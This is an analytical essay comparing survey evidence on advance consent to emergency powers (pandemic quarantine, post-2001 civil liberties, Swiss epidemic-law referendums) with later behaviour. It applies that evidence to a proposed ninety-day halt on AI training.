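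Peter Doshi objected that the survey answers would be a guide to behaviour only if the next pandemic resembled the one people had imagined. His letter was published with a reply from the survey team as *Popular and Scientific Attitudes Regarding Pandemic Influenza* (Doshi, Blendon and colleagues, 2008). The swine flu pandemic arrived the following year and was mild for most people.

### When the question mentions arrest

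In late 2004 Blendon and colleagues asked people in four places whether they favoured quarantining anyone who might have been exposed to a serious contagious disease. They then asked whether people would still favour it if the authorities could arrest those who refused. *Public perceptions of quarantine* (Tracy, Rea and Upshur, 2009) and Bioethics Today's *Yes We Love Quarantine. Please Don't Do It* report the results.

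| | Favour quarantine | Still favour it with arrest |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76% | 42% |
| Hong Kong | 81% | Between 50% and 70% |
| Singapore | 89% | Between 50% and 70% |
| Taiwan | 95% | 70% |

At least 34 in every 100 Americans therefore favoured quarantine only if nobody was jailed for refusing it. Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to favour quarantine in general (90 percent against 76 percent), but less likely to favour it when people could be jailed for refusing (33 percent against 46 percent).

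Tracy and colleagues found a similar drop in Toronto after the city's SARS outbreak. In their 2005 survey of 500 people, 94 percent called quarantine a good way to stop an outbreak, but only 58 percent thought health officials should be able to lock up people who disobeyed. Support depended on the penalty, though, since 78 percent supported "a fine or jail" for people who broke quarantine on purpose.

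Mentioning penalties might reduce support for the training halt less than this, because the penalties would fall on companies and hardly any respondents would fear arrest. But a poll that left out enforcement would measure support only for a request to stop training, which is a much weaker policy than an order.

### Promising to stay at home and doing it

The table compares promises to isolate or get tested with what people reported doing. The American and Australian figures are for swine flu, and the British ones are for COVID-19 in late January 2021.

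| | Said they would | Reported doing it |
|---|---|---|
| United States: stay at home with flu | 94% (2006) | 75% (2009) |
| Australia: stay at home after exposure to flu | 97.5% (2007) | 84.5% (2009, Melbourne households) |
| Britain: isolate fully with COVID-19 symptoms | 71% | 52% |
| Britain: request a test with COVID-19 symptoms | 62% | 22% |

In every row, people did less than they had said they would, but the American comparison is loose. According to *Self-reported anticipated compliance with physician advice to stay home*, the 75 percent comes from a June 2009 survey in which 236 people reported flu-like symptoms in their household. Some of these households may have had ordinary colds, whereas the 2006 question described a severe disease and advice from health officials.

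The Australian evidence is more informative, because researchers surveyed people in 2007 and put the same question to 830 of them again during the pandemic. *Responses to Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Australia* found that 97.5 percent were willing to accept a week of home quarantine in 2007 and 96 percent in 2009, so their answers hardly changed when they faced a real pandemic. Yet about 15 percent of the households surveyed for *Recommendations for and compliance with social restrictions during implementation of school closures* did not stay at home as required. This suggests that the shortfall arose because people do not always do what they say they will, and not because the emergency was hypothetical when they were first asked.

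The closest comparison is British, because people with and without symptoms answered in the same week about the same rules. In *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021) asked people with recent symptoms whether they had left home, and asked people without symptoms what would make them leave home if symptoms began the next morning. Over the three months to January, 42.5 percent of 1,213 people with symptoms had isolated fully, while around 70 percent of those without symptoms intended to if they developed them. The isolation figure for January alone rests on only 83 people with symptoms, so the true share that month could be anywhere from 41 to 63 percent.

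The comparison was still between different people. Those with symptoms were about ten years younger on average and under more financial strain, so some of the gap may reflect who fell ill. But some had been ill for only a day or two and may have gone out later, which would make the true gap wider.

Many people who broke the rules had not changed their minds about isolating. Only about half the public could name the main symptoms of COVID-19, and common reasons for going out included buying groceries, going to work and thinking the symptoms were mild. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* also reports that many breaches, such as exercising outdoors away from other people, carried little risk. People imagining the disease picture an obvious case, so they don't consider having to decide whether a cough counts as a symptom. The danger threshold for AI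 would raise the same problem if people pictured a machine running amok and the Secretary of Commerce had only a disputed test result.

The gap between what people promise and what they do in a crisis is not always large. During SARS, Toronto quarantined 23,103 contacts of patients and recorded non-compliance by only 0.1 percent of them, or about 23 people. That figure probably covers only the breaches officials discovered, so it is not comparable with the anonymous British survey.

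### Following the same people

Comparing an earlier promise with the same person's later conduct avoids the problem of different samples. Psychologists have done this many times for ordinary behaviour and call the difference the intention-behaviour gap. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. In the studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening that were detailed enough to analyse further, a median of 47 percent of people who intended to act did not, while only 7 percent of those who did not intend to act did so.

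For personal effort of this kind, people who say no are much more likely to do as they said than people who say yes. If 80 people in every 100 said they would do something and 20 said they wouldn't, then at those rates about 42 of the first group and one of the second would act. That is a little over half the 80 expected from the survey.

A correlation cannot show that intentions cause behaviour, since habit could produce both. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention (0.66 standard deviations) produced a small-to-medium change in behaviour (0.36). If a campaign greatly increases people's stated willingness to follow an emergency rule, the increase in how many follow it should be smaller.

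Jung Eun Kang, Michael Lindell and Carla Prater (2007) asked Gulf Coast residents how they would respond to a hurricane, then compared the answers with what the same people did in Hurricane Lili two years later. The residents had accurately predicted where they would get information, how they would travel, how many vehicles they would take and what kind of shelter they would use. Their record was better than the British one, probably because hurricanes are familiar on the Gulf Coast and households can settle these practical matters in advance.

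Whether people leave at all is harder to predict, because it depends on what happens on the day. Earl Baker's 1991 review of surveys from twelve hurricanes found that how dangerous the area was and what local officials did were among the strongest influences on who evacuated. Someone who plans to stay may leave when a police officer knocks on the door, and someone who plans to leave may stay if no order comes, so answers given beforehand can overestimate or underestimate evacuation.

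This research applies poorly to AI companies, which have lawyers and can be inspected. But a halt needs more complete obedience than an epidemic rule, which still slows the disease if only half of infected people isolate. A single laboratory that ignored the halt could train the dangerous system. If each of five laboratories had an independent 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all five obeyed would be only 59 percent (0.9⁵).

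### What happened under lockdown

How much people changed their behaviour in spring 2020 was consistent with what they had promised in 2006. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses to compare places in the same commuting area that had different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Most people evidently stayed away for their own reasons, such as fear of infection.

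These records count visits, not people, so we can't use them to check whether 92 percent avoided public events. The closest figures come from surveys. In *Respiratory virus circulation during the first year of the COVID‐19 pandemic*, which followed a group of American households, 69.6 percent of adults said in July and August 2020 that they always avoided gatherings of ten or more. This may not be another case of people doing less than they had said they would, because the 2006 question was about one month of restrictions, and by then the pandemic had lasted more than four months.

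People may have worn masks more than they expected to. In 2003, 61 percent of Americans said they would want a mask on a domestic flight if another passenger was coughing a lot. In the household study, 89.8 percent always wore one in public. The places and the rules differed too much for a firm comparison.

### Support for the measures themselves

Public support for coercive measures was high when COVID-19 arrived. In a February 2020 poll reported by the World Economic Forum (2020), around 80 percent favoured mandatory quarantine for people suspected of having the disease. The day after the British government announced a lockdown in March, YouGov found 93 percent in favour. That month, researchers writing for the Tokyo Foundation asked 3,000 Americans about eight constitutionally questionable measures, including forced quarantine in a government facility, and found broad acceptance among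 supporters of both parties.

This finding suggests that people accept more coercion in a crisis than they say they will beforehand, since only 42 percent of Americans supported quarantine with the threat of arrest in 2004. The two results are not directly comparable, because a government facility is not a jail and people answered the 2004 question when no disease was spreading. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2004 question word for word in spring 2020, which would have been an inexpensive way to settle the matter.

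Support also varied with the measure. *Lives versus Livelihoods?* reports an international survey in which 73 percent backed mandatory quarantine for infected or exposed people but only 56 percent backed mandatory vaccination. *Public attitude towards quarantine during the COVID-19 outbreak* found that 92 percent of respondents in Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began, supported fines or imprisonment for breaking quarantine. Most of the Hubei respondents were young adults, and people living under an authoritarian government may be careful about how they answer surveys.

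Living through restrictions can make people less willing to accept them again. *Preferences for Nonpharmaceutical Interventions During the Endemic Phase of COVID-19* reports an experiment in which people in Singapore chose between packages of measures against a new variant. Sixty-one percent belonged to a group that preferred no restrictions, although it tolerated indoor masks and moderate limits on restaurants. In 2004, the year after SARS, 89 percent of Singaporeans had favoured quarantine. The contrast exaggerates the change, because the later experiment offered harsher measures against a disease that most people had by then survived. Still, a government that used the halt once could find the public much less willing to accept a second.

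### Emergency powers after September 2001

Polls on civil liberties come closer to a true before-and-after test. In April 1997, 32 percent of Americans with an opinion thought that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The Pew Research Center asked the same question days after the attacks of September 2001, and 55 percent of all respondents said yes. By mid-2004 the share was just under 40 percent. People had underestimated how much liberty they would later think they had to give up, and about two-thirds of the increase disappeared within three years.

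A differently worded question gives the opposite result. In April 1995 and August 1996, 57 and 58 percent of those with an opinion told the Los Angeles Times that they would give up some civil liberties "if that were necessary to curb terrorism". In a survey that began in November 2001, only 45 percent chose security over liberty when asked in general terms. Part of the difference must come from the phrase "if that were necessary", which asks people to assume the government's case is right before they judge it. A question about the halt that began "if a halt were necessary to prevent a catastrophe" would have the same fault.

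Davis and Silver (2004) conducted the November survey and reported it in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*. They found that people who felt more threatened were less protective of civil liberties, but that this depended on trust in the government. Darren Davis gives the detailed results in his book *Negative Liberty* (Russell Sage Foundation). Seventy-two percent would treat people as suspect because of their associations, but only 35 percent would accept wider wiretapping and only 10 percent would accept limits on peaceful protest. Threatened people who always trusted the federal government took the pro-liberty side about half the time, while people who felt safe and never trusted it did so about 70 percent of the time.

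Davis also interviewed some of the same people again in 2003 and 2004. The share who chose liberty on most items rose only from 61 to 65 percent, a much smaller recovery than in Pew's polls. Trust in the government had fallen back to about 30 percent by late 2004, according to the Independent Institute's review of the book. Congress had passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within weeks of the attacks, and had set several provisions to expire. It made most of those provisions permanent in 2006, after trust had fallen.

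### Rights and trust in the pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. At the start, 77 percent of people said they were willing to sacrifice some of their own rights "during a crisis like the current one" for the health of society. The share was 83 percent in China and 42 percent in Japan.

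The researchers also tested whether fear caused this willingness. They showed half of one sample how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in health worries (a typical difference between people) raised willingness to give up rights by 16 percentage points. With the extra worry, people would accept tracking everybody's phones if it saved at least about 41 of every 100 lives that the virus would otherwise take, compared with 55 without the extra worry.

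In an earlier version of the work, Alsan and colleagues reported that willingness fell by about a third of a standard deviation between March and mid-June 2020, or roughly 10 to 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no measure. It then levelled off until October and had begun to rise slowly by November. They had not asked these questions before the pandemic, so they could measure how quickly willingness faded but not how far it had risen. The agree-or-disagree format may also have inflated the 77 percent figure.

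Trust in governments also rose for a time. Damien Bol and colleagues compared Western Europeans who answered a survey just before their country locked down with others who answered just after, and found slightly higher trust in the second group. Dominik Schraff attributed the rise in the Netherlands mainly to fear as infections grew, not to approval of the lockdown. But governments do not always gain support in a crisis. In Spain, Francesc Amat and colleagues found that exposure to the pandemic was associated with lower support for the government in office.

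A single scandal damaged that confidence in England. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across the country during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were surveying more than 40,000 people, found that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic dropped within days in England but not in Scotland or Wales. The drop came two months into the lockdown, and a ninety-day halt would still have a month left at that point.

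### What an advance refusal is worth

Overall, the evidence indicates that people usually promise more personal effort than they deliver, but often accept more government power than they said they would when they are frightened. A poll taken outside a crisis could therefore overstate how well people would follow emergency rules and understate how many would support them.

An advance refusal is therefore as doubtful as advance consent. In 1997 about two-thirds of Americans with an opinion saw no need to give up civil liberties to fight terrorism, but four years later most people thought it was necessary. A government that treated the 1997 answer as a binding refusal would have held people to a view they had since dropped. Treating the 2001 answer as lasting permission would also have been a mistake, because opinion soon changed again. If most people rejected the training halt today, opponents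 could not assume that the public would still reject it after an AI disaster, and supporters could not assume that a later surge in approval would last ninety days.

A surge in support for the halt after an attack can come from fear or from a reasonable response to new evidence. A pollster could separate the two by asking opponents now what evidence would change their minds. If they came to support the halt after an AI system did what they had described, they would be acting on their earlier judgement. If they switched after a frightening incident that met none of their conditions, fear would be the more likely explanation.

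The surveys after 2001 and in 2020 mostly lack the same people's answers to the same question from before the crisis, which would be the most useful data. Researchers could still collect such answers for AI. Every few months, they could ask members of a panel like Annenberg's whether they would accept a ninety-day halt, specifying the threshold, the responsible official and one drawback in the question. After the first serious AI incident, they could ask again within a week, then after three months and a year.

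## The Swiss vote on epidemic powers in 2013 and what followed in the pandemic

On 22 September 2013, Swiss voters approved a new Epidemics Act, which gave the government emergency powers against epidemics. The Act won 60.0 percent of the vote on a turnout of 46.8 percent, so about 28 percent of the electorate voted yes. More than six years later, in February and March 2020, the government used these powers against COVID-19. Voters later voted three times on a second law, the COVID-19 Act, which gave the government further powers.

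### Three levels of emergency

The Epidemics Act replaced a 1970 law. The outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and swine flu in 2009 had persuaded the government to update the old one, according to Strasser's short history of the vote, *Warnungen vor Zwangsimpfungen schrecken die Mehrheit nicht* (2019). The Act distinguishes three situations, and as the danger grows, power moves from the cantons, Switzerland's regional states, to the Federal Council, the national government of seven ministers.

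| Situation | Official example | Who orders measures | When it begins and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tuberculosis or a local measles outbreak | Mostly the cantons | Does not apply |
| Special | SARS or a moderate flu pandemic | Federal Council, after consulting the cantons | Depends on conditions in Article 6 |
| Extraordinary | A pandemic like that of 1918 | Federal Council | Not specified |

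These examples come from *Das neue Epidemiengesetz* (2013), a factsheet that the Federal Office of Public Health (BAG) published two months before the vote.

A special situation can arise when the usual authorities cannot contain an outbreak that threatens to spread, endangers public health or could seriously damage the economy. It can also arise when the World Health Organization (WHO) has declared an international emergency that threatens Switzerland too. The Federal Council may then restrict individuals or the whole population, require doctors to help, and make vaccination compulsory for certain groups, such as people whose work exposes them to the disease.

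Article 7, on the extraordinary situation, is a single sentence. It allows the Federal Council to order the "necessary measures" in all or part of the country, but it does not define an extraordinary situation, list the measures or set a time limit.

BAG called the article "declaratory" because it only restated a power that the Federal Council already had under the constitution. It also argued that a detailed definition was impossible, since emergency powers exist for threats that nobody can foresee. Netzwerk Impfentscheid, the vaccine-sceptical group that led the campaign against the Act, complained in its leaflet *Gegen Impf- und Gentechnik-Abenteuer NEIN zum neuen Epidemiengesetzt EpG!* of "rubber paragraphs" that officials could stretch. It pointed out that five cantons, two parties and several associations had asked for a definition during the official consultation and had not got one.

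The opponents had a good case on this point. BAG described the constitutional power as covering serious disturbances of public order or internal security that have occurred or are imminent. The leaflet suggested nearly the same test, a serious disturbance of public health that has occurred or is imminent. Parliament could have written such a test into Article 7 without having to foresee every disease. Officials would still have had to judge what counted as serious, but voters would have known roughly what they were approving.

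If Article 7 only restated an existing power, voters also had no way to refuse it. Had they rejected the Act, the Federal Council would have kept its emergency powers under the constitution and the law of 1970. Voters had arguably consented to the power when they approved the constitution in 1999, but few of them can have had epidemics in mind. A no vote would have made a difference to the special situation, because it was new.

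### What the campaign was about

The government sent every voter Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 22. September 2013* (2013), a booklet with eight pages on the Act and the arguments for and against it. The term "extraordinary situation" does not appear in those pages. The government explained that a dangerous, fast-spreading disease would require nationwide measures, but the only such measure it described was compulsory vaccination for certain groups. It did not tell voters in those pages that it might close schools, shops or restaurants. That power was in Article 40, in the 26 pages of legal text that followed.

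The opponents' page in the booklet mentioned Article 7 only to warn that it could make vaccination compulsory for everyone. They also objected to sex education in schools, the sharing of health data and the influence of the WHO. In their leaflet, they said they were arguing about when the government should be allowed to override personal rights, not for or against vaccination. That was the right question to ask about an emergency power. But they also claimed that a nationwide cold would be enough to justify forced vaccination, which was false, because the Act did not let anyone vaccinate people against their will.

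The debate was also quiet. Strasser describes it as overshadowed by a vote on military conscription held the same day. The third question on the ballot, whether 24 petrol-station shops could sell their full range of goods between one and five in the morning, received the most media coverage. We would expect this low attention to the epidemics vote from preparedness apathy, since SARS was a decade old by then and swine flu had been mild.

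### What voters thought they were approving

Interviewers questioned 1,513 eligible voters within 13 days of the vote, as part of the long-running VOX survey series. Fossati, Milic and Widmer (2013) analysed the answers in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 22. September 2013*. Respondents said in their own words what the Act was about, and the table groups them by the first thing they mentioned.

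| First answer | Voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory vaccination | 51% | 38% |
| New powers for the Federal Council | 10% | 2% |
| Vaccination in general, or recommendations | 9% | 5% |
| Updating the old law, or something else | 13% | 7% |
| Don't know | 17% | 49% |

Only one voter in ten began by mentioning the powers that the government would use in 2020. Some of the others probably knew about these powers but thought of vaccination first, so 10 percent is the minimum share who knew. Still, 17 percent of people who had voted within the previous two weeks could not say what the Act was about, compared with 10 percent for the petrol-station law.

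The decision was also unusually hard. Thirty-eight percent of voters found it difficult, compared with 9 percent for conscription and 16 percent for the petrol stations, and 44 percent decided only in the last two weeks. People who struggle with a decision have at least noticed that it is complicated, so these figures do not suggest carelessness.

The 1970 law already let cantons make vaccination compulsory, and the new Act limited this power to particular groups facing a serious danger. But most of those who mentioned compulsory vaccination thought the Act would introduce it. More than half of the people who expected compulsory vaccination still voted yes. Among all voters, 48 percent agreed that the state could now order forced vaccination too easily, and 47 percent disagreed. Among yes-voters, 31 percent agreed, so they had accepted a law that they thought had a serious fault.

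Fossati and colleagues conclude that many citizens would support compulsory vaccination, at least during an acute threat. That seems fair. However, accepting a harsh measure implies accepting a milder one only if the two are of the same kind. Someone who would accept compulsory vaccination for everyone would presumably accept it for nurses on a cancer ward, but might still object to the government closing their restaurant.

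People's reasons for voting yes give a more favourable picture. The main reason was protecting the population for 21 percent of yes-voters, support for compulsory vaccination for 20 percent, and more federal powers for 18 percent. Including second and third reasons, the share who mentioned federal powers was 25 percent. But yes-voters were 28 percent of the electorate, so about 5 percent of eligible voters approved the Act mainly because of those powers, and about 7 percent gave them as a reason at all. Many of these people wanted the national government to take over important responsibilities and may not have thought about what it would do with them.

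### From the ballot to the shutdown

The Act came into force in January 2016. On 28 February 2020, three days after Switzerland confirmed its first case of COVID-19, the Federal Council declared a special situation and banned events of more than 1,000 people, which forced the Geneva Motor Show to cancel. Voters could have foreseen an order of this kind from BAG's factsheet, which, unlike the booklet, did not reach every household. The factsheet's example was the 2003 Basel watch and jewellery fair, which had to follow strict health rules because of SARS.

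On 16 March the Federal Council declared an extraordinary situation and closed restaurants, leisure facilities and most shops. Schools had already stopped teaching in classrooms. The extraordinary situation lasted until 19 June, when the country returned to the special situation.

The Federal Council's *COVID-19 Act* (2021), an official summary for voters, explains that the Epidemics Act provided no legal basis for some of the necessary measures, so the government also issued emergency rules under the constitution. For example, the Epidemics Act had no rules on financial aid for businesses, which became urgent when businesses were closed. In 2013 the public had therefore voted on only part of what an epidemic would require. The missing part included compensation, which participants in the American and Australian pandemic meetings had treated as a condition of their support.

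Under Swiss law, emergency rules of this kind lapse after six months unless the government has sent parliament a bill to replace them. Parliament passed the COVID-19 Act in September 2020 and put it into force immediately. The act gave the Federal Council additional powers to fight the pandemic, but it mainly dealt with financial aid, such as support for short-time work, lost income and businesses in hardship.

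### Three votes on the COVID-19 Act

In Switzerland, opponents of a new law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. They did this three times with the COVID-19 Act. According to Swissinfo's *Why the Swiss have voted three times on the Covid-19 law*, Liechtenstein was the only other country whose citizens could vote on the legal basis for pandemic measures.

| Vote | Yes | Turnout | Yes votes as a share of the electorate |
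|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics Act, September 2013 | 60.0% | 46.8% | 28% |
| COVID-19 Act, June 2021 | 60.2% | About 60% | 36% |
| First amendment put to a vote, November 2021 | 62.0% | 65.7% | 41% |
| Extension, June 2023 | 61.9% | 42.5% | 26% |

The yes share of the vote was almost the same in November 2021 as in 2013, but many more people voted. About 41 percent of the electorate voted yes, nearly half as many again as in 2013. The amendment extended financial aid and contact tracing, and created the COVID certificate, which showed that a person had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. For a time people needed one to enter a restaurant. Voters had clearly noticed the question. The campaign was bitter, with attacks on journalists at demonstrations, and turnout was the fourth-highest in Swiss history.

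By June 2023 no restrictions remained. The Federal Council's *COVID-19 Act* (2023) describes the extension as a way for the authorities to act quickly if a dangerous variant appeared before mid-2024. This third vote was therefore advance consent, like the vote in 2013, except that voters now knew what a pandemic was like. About the same share voted yes, but turnout fell below the 2013 level. Turnout also depends on what else is on the ballot, but many people seem to have lost interest in emergency powers once the emergency was over.

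### Nominal consent

On a first reading, the public's consent in the 2013 vote was only nominal. The VOX survey supports this reading for the 2020 closures. Few voters mentioned government powers, the booklet's explanation left out the closures, and Article 7 was so vague that even an attentive reader could not have predicted what the government would do under it.

Voters had a fair opportunity to read the full text, but in the booklet the government chose to explain the part that people were already arguing about. A voter who read all eight pages carefully would have learned a lot about vaccination and nothing about lockdowns. A referendum on the ninety-day halt could go wrong in the same way if the campaign were mostly about data centres.

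The consent was real in some respects. People who voted yes to protect the population in an epidemic understood the law's purpose, and the government used the law for that purpose. They had agreed with this aim and that the national government should act, but they had not judged the means.

### Delegation through trust

Trust in the government was more closely linked to how people voted than their party or their position on the left-right scale. Among voters who trusted the government, 69 percent voted yes, compared with 40 percent of those who distrusted it. Those who trusted it made up 58 percent of voters in the survey and cast about two-thirds of the yes votes. Assuming trust itself caused the whole difference, the Act would have failed if fewer than about a third of voters had trusted the government.

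Trust may not have caused all of it. University graduates, for example, were unusually favourable to the Act, with 78 percent voting yes, and they may also trust the government more. But 16 percent of yes-voters gave somebody's recommendation, usually the Federal Council's, as a reason for their vote. Only 24 percent of them had known from the start how they would vote, compared with 42 percent of those who voted yes because they supported vaccination.

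Voters seem to have used trust as a shortcut, which was fairly sensible. The Federal Council had an interest in the outcome because the Act would give it more power, but the doctors' association and every major party except the right-wing Swiss People's Party also supported the Act, and parliament had passed it by 149 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 2 in the other. A voter with no time to read the text had good reason to think it was not a power grab.

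It is less clear whom these voters were trusting. Parliament elects the Federal Council, and by March 2020 only three of the seven ministers of 2013 were still in office. Voters had relied on the institution, and on its future members being much like those of 2013. If an emergency power has no expiry date, the people who eventually use it may not be the people voters trusted. This risk was smaller in Switzerland than in most countries, because the same large parties have shared the government for decades.

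Voters' trust in the government to handle epidemics explains the 2013 result better than considered approval of the Act's contents does. Ministers could therefore have claimed in March 2020 that voters had left epidemics to them, but not that voters had agreed to the closures.

### Consent completed later

A third interpretation is that the later votes provided the informed approval that was missing in 2013. The principle of ratification requires knowledge of the material facts, and by 2021 voters had lived through the restrictions and knew many of those facts. The political scientist Giada Gianola told Swissinfo that each approval had "strengthened the legitimacy of the decisions".

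The votes also had consequences, because under the Swiss constitution an urgent law that opponents challenge lapses a year after parliament passes it unless voters approve it. A no vote in 2023 would have ended the extended provisions in mid-December. Ratification is safer when a power ends unless voters approve it, although in Switzerland the vote takes place only if opponents collect enough signatures.

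But none of the three votes on the COVID-19 Act was about the closures of March 2020. The Federal Council had lifted the extraordinary situation a year before the first vote. A separate law, the Epidemics Act, still governed measures such as compulsory masks, so a no vote would not have abolished them. A shopkeeper who thought the shutdown had been a mistake could have voted yes in June 2021 to keep receiving aid. The November vote combined aid, contact tracing and the certificate in one question, so people who wanted only some of these had to accept or reject them all.

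The first vote also came late, 15 months after the shutdown began, when a ninety-day halt would have been over for a year. Gianola saw a strong argument against such referendums, because a no vote could have left the government and parliament struggling to manage a complex global crisis. Voters may have had the same worry. If people vote yes partly because they fear having no legal framework, the result shows that they prefer the government's rules to a gap in the law, which is weaker than agreeing with the rules.

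Emotions may also have affected the result. Gianola cites a Swiss study from 2021 in which fear of COVID-19 raised trust in the government and anger lowered it, so some people may have voted yes during the pandemic partly out of fear. But support was just as high among those who voted in 2023, after the danger had receded, which is some evidence that fear was not the main reason.

The later votes show lasting majority support among voters for a legal framework that let the government manage the pandemic. They can make up for the missing consent to that framework, but they cannot make the 2013 vote an advance agreement to a shutdown that few people had pictured.

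### What similar totals leave open

The yes votes of 60 percent in 2013 and 62 percent in November 2021 are consistent with a public that approved the powers in advance and still approved of them in the crisis, but also with a great deal of switching between the two votes. The table shows two ways 100 eligible people could have produced these results, assuming for simplicity that the electorate stayed the same.

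| Out of 100 eligible people | Little switching | Much switching |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in 2013 and in November 2021 | 28 | 8 |
| Yes in 2013, no in 2021 | 0 | 12 |
| Yes in 2013, did not vote in 2021 | 0 | 8 |
| Yes only in 2021 | 13 | 33 |
| **Total yes in 2013** | **28** | **28** |
| **Total yes in 2021** | **41** | **41** |

In the first case, everyone who had consented in advance stood by that consent. In the second, most of them did not, and the government won its 2021 majority with votes from other people. The totals are even consistent with nobody having voted yes both times, though that is very unlikely.

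In 2013 only Uri, Schwyz and the two Appenzell cantons voted no. In November 2021 only two of these four, Schwyz and Appenzell Innerrhoden, voted no. This overlap suggests that political attitudes carried over, but a canton can vote the same way twice even if many of its residents switch sides.

The VOX survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether those who had voted yes out of trust in the government still backed the law when restaurants closed. Researchers would have needed to interview the same people in 2013, in spring 2020 and in 2021. Asking people in 2021 how they had voted eight years earlier would be a poor substitute, because many would have forgotten and others might misremember their vote as matching their current opinion.

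The totals also don't show that the 2013 vote made the public more willing to accept restrictions. The British overwhelmingly supported their first lockdown without having held any such vote. The totals are evidence against the opposite worry, that people would turn against emergency powers once they had experienced them. If the approval of 2013 had collapsed completely, the government would probably have lost at least one of the three later votes, especially the one in November 2021, when opponents were highly motivated and turnout was high.

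### Revising the Act after the pandemic

The Swiss are now revising the Epidemics Act they voted on in 2013. In November 2023 the interior ministry (EDI) began a consultation on changes, explaining in its *Teilrevision des Epidemiengesetzes* (2023) that the pandemic had shown the need for better rules. The consultation ran until March 2024, according to the *Ergebnisbericht der Vernehmlassung* (2025) from the Federal Office of Public Health (BAG). The Federal Council sent parliament its proposal in August 2025, and the upper house was due to debate it on 22 September 2026.

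Under the proposal, the Federal Council would formally declare when a special situation begins and ends. It would also set the aims and principles of the response with the cantons' involvement. Both levels of government would have to prepare as soon as a special situation threatened. The conference of cantonal health ministers, the GDK (2026), supported these changes in its recommendations to parliament.

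The disputes are now mostly about money. A committee of the upper house wants the cantons to maintain and pay for spare hospital capacity. The health ministers reject this because they would rather move scarce staff where they are needed. The ministers also oppose rules on financial aid for businesses, arguing that companies would prepare less for a crisis if they could count on aid. They may be right, but without such rules voters would again have to judge the power to close businesses without knowing whether the owners would receive any help.

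The committee also wants to define more precisely when the authorities may make vaccination compulsory. According to the GDK, no Swiss authority has used this power under the Act, and none seriously considered using it against COVID-19. The issue that dominated the 2013 campaign therefore played almost no part in how the government used the Act.

If parliament passes the revision, opponents could again collect signatures and force a referendum. The government could then use the voting booklet to describe the closures of 2020, explain who would pay for them next time, and tell voters whether a no vote would remove the power to order them or leave it in the constitution.
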